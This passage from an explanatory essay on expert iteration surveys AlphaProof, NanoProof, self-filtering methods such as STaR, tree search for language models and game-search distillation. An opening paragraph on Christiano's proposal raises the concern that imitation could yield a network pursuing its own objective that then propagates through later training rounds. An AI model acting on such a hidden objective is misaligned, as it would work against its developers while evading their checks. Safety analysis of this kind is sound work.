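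Another participant put the chance that "we'd be fine" without any coordination at about 50%, and was immediately asked which risks and outcomes that covered. These estimates are guesses, and early experiments may not settle the matter, since a safety method could fail because the problem is too hard, because people picked the wrong method, or because they started too soon.

Christiano's essay describes a proposal, so there is no trained network to examine. But the safety argument depends on what such a network would do internally. If imitation produced a network that pursued some objective of its own, the next round would build its expert from copies of that network.

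### AlphaProof: a proof checker in place of the rules

Proofs in formal mathematics can be checked reliably, unlike the results of deliberation. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a series of systems that use this check, starting with expert iteration in Lean, followed by HyperTree Proof Search, which used a search method related to MCTS, and then DeepMind's AlphaProof.

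Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's algorithm. A second model translated about a million informal problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of formal training problems at 80 million, and points out that the translations needn't be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement to prove or disprove.

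At the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, which amounts to running the whole loop for one problem.

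*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rebuilds AlphaProof's design with open data and explains how the search works. A position is a list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a command such as "use induction on n". Lean carries out the tactic and returns the goals that remain. The program needs only one successful tactic for a goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into parts, the program has to prove every part.

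The reward is −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof tree. Suppose induction leaves a base case that takes two more tactics and an inductive case that takes five. The proof uses eight tactics, but its depth is 1 + 5 = 6, because only the longest branch counts. This reward favours proofs that break a problem into independent pieces. The network learns to suggest tactics and to predict the remaining depth, which serves as the value.

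A prover has no opponent, so it runs one search for the whole theorem instead of a new search for each move. It also needs another source of suitably hard problems, because no opponent improves along with it. Kripner and Straka use a "matchmaker" that mostly avoids theorems the program has never proved and those it now proves every time.

NanoProof also differs from AlphaZero in its training target, which is the tactics in its successful proofs rather than the visit distribution of the search. The improvement operator is therefore the search together with Lean's proof check, which discards everything that didn't lead to a proof. Successful proofs can still contain useless steps, and in one run NanoProof shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic before training on them. The interface to Lean also accepted some invalid proofs, so Kripner and Straka rechecked every final proof as a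 separate Lean file.

NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a set of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, with 16 attempts at each. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Large language models that write whole proofs as text solve many more of the problems, 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover, but their training used far more computation. Nobody knows which approach would solve more problems with equal computation.

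Lean computes the exact goals that remain after each tactic and gives them to NanoProof's network, whereas a model that writes a proof without feedback has to predict them. This suggests that the model without feedback has more need to represent future proof states internally, but Kripner and Straka counted the proofs found and didn't examine the network's internals.

### Provers that need less tree search

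AlphaProof's 2026 successor, AlphaProof Nexus, relies more on general language models. It revises its proofs in response to errors from Lean, and its fullest version coordinates several agents with an evolutionary algorithm and calls the original AlphaProof as a tool. *DeepMind AI System Explores Research-Level Mathematics Problems* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that Nexus solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for more than 50 years. The most basic version, which consists mainly of a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine but used more computation on the harder ones.

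Nexus also proved 44 (9%) of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested general language models on the same conjectures at a similar cost. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. These models may be newer than those in Nexus's tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, but it shows that strong results no longer require AlphaZero's algorithm.

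Some provers still use tree search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, which combines MCTS with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad. The newest system in DeepMind's line is AlphaProof Code. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that its agents proved in Lean that the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal works as intended, down to the machine instructions.

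### Filtering a language model's own answers

The simplest form of expert iteration for language models uses no tree search. In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning for many questions, trains on the attempts that reach the known answer, and repeats the process. ReST (2023) similarly alternates between generating a large batch of outputs and training on the ones with the best scores.

Here the improvement operator is sampling followed by a filter. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, the target is

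π′(y) = π(y) / P for correct answers, and 0 for the rest,

where P is the model's total probability of answering correctly. This is the limit of the softmax formula from regularised policy optimisation, π(y)·exp(R(y)/λ), when the reward R is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others and λ shrinks to zero. The target is always right, so with a perfect check and perfect imitation the model would improve on every question it can sometimes answer.

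This method works only if the model already answers correctly some of the time. With a 1% chance of success, 100 samples include at least one correct answer 63% of the time. With a chance of one in a million, they almost never do, and the model learns nothing from the question. The filter also doesn't identify which steps in a correct answer mattered. If it checks only the final answer, it will accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, whereas Lean would reject it.

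### Why tree search is difficult in language

A tree search should in principle do better than a filter, because it can compare individual steps and return to promising ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an unsuccessful attempt at this in its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It had the model divide answers into steps, used a value model to guide a search over them, and trained both models on the results. Search could help while the model was answering, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model.

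DeepSeek blamed the number of possible continuations and the value model. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 6 × 10⁵¹ ways to write the next ten tokens, compared with about 10²³ sequences of ten moves in Go. Most of the model's possible continuations are nonsense that it would never write, but many are sensible. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, at the risk that the search would get stuck on mediocre answers.

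The values are hard to learn because half-finished reasoning is hard to judge. A solution with a mistake in it may still succeed if the model later notices the mistake, so its value depends heavily on which model continues it. A poor value model then misdirects every step of the search. DeepSeek had a better check in its earlier Lean prover, which combined MCTS with rewards from the proof assistant (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*).

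Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe another obstacle in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. The exploration bonus in UCT depends on how often the search has visited a branch, but in language, two branches may contain the same idea in different words. In one of their examples, the search had visited a solution by substitution eight times. A reworded version of that solution and a different approach had each been visited once, so UCT treated the two as equally new.

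They calculated how much reward is lost to exploration in a simple choice between strategies. If each inferior strategy can be worded in m ways, counting each wording separately eventually loses m times as much reward as using one count for all of them. A similar result holds for a tree under further assumptions.

Their remedy uses the language model's internal activations to estimate how familiar an idea is. Each time the search meets a set of activations, the program pairs the set with new random labels of +1 or −1 and trains a small extra layer to predict the labels. After n visits to the same activations, the best prediction is the average of n random signs, and the square of that average has an expected value of 1/n. A small squared output therefore means that the search has met those activations often. Reworded solutions produce similar activations, so they share much of the same count.

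Compared with ordinary tree search, using these counts in both training and answering raised average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 percentage points for the model Qwen2.5-7B and 4.37 for Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues note that tree-based training has often done little better than GRPO, which samples a group of answers without a tree and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

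Their own training step is closer to GRPO than to AlphaZero. The tree assigns each reasoning step a value Q, and training makes the step more likely if Q is above the average result for that question and less likely if it is below. Unlike AlphaZero's network, the model doesn't learn to imitate visit counts. Training without an opponent has a weakness here, because if every attempt at a question succeeds, or every attempt fails, Q always equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

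### Teaching a language model from searches of board games

Another approach keeps the search in games, where it works, and trains a language model on records of the searches. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained MuZero-like programs on Connect Four and three other small games. They turned each search into a written explanation that compares the chosen move with an alternative and, where possible, includes the opponent's reply. A program replayed every line of moves to confirm it was legal.

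Training the smallest model only to imitate these explanations cut its share of legal moves in unfamiliar games from 65% to 35%. Molfetta and colleagues got better results when the model wrote its own answers and a frozen teacher, which could also see the explanation, supplied a target for each next word. As in DAgger, the model gets corrections in the situations it actually reaches.

A control experiment used the same training method, but a simple rule-based player with no search supplied the moves and explanations. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and win rates in games not used in training.

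| Model | Maths: before | Maths: rules | Maths: search | Wins: before | Wins: rules | Wins: search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest Qwen model gained 12.5 points in mathematics, but 9.8 of them came without any search. Part of that 9.8 may be a base model learning to follow instructions and present an answer properly, since the models with more training gained little or nothing. Search made a clearer difference in the games, where it beat the rule-based control by seven to ten points for three of the four. Even this is uncertain, because most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each model had played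 about 20 games, in which case ten points is a difference of two games.

The search is an improvement operator only for the game-playing networks, because the language model never guides it. The loop therefore stops after one round of imitation, and the search doesn't get better when the language model improves.

Molfetta and colleagues checked whether the language model had learned to choose moves the way a search does. They compared its moves with those of a fresh 50-simulation search and found that the model won more often when it picked highly valued moves that the search also preferred. They interpret this as a sign that the model ranks moves by their consequences. But the evidence comes from the model's moves and written reasoning, and a model that had learned good rules of thumb for these games would also often agree with the search.
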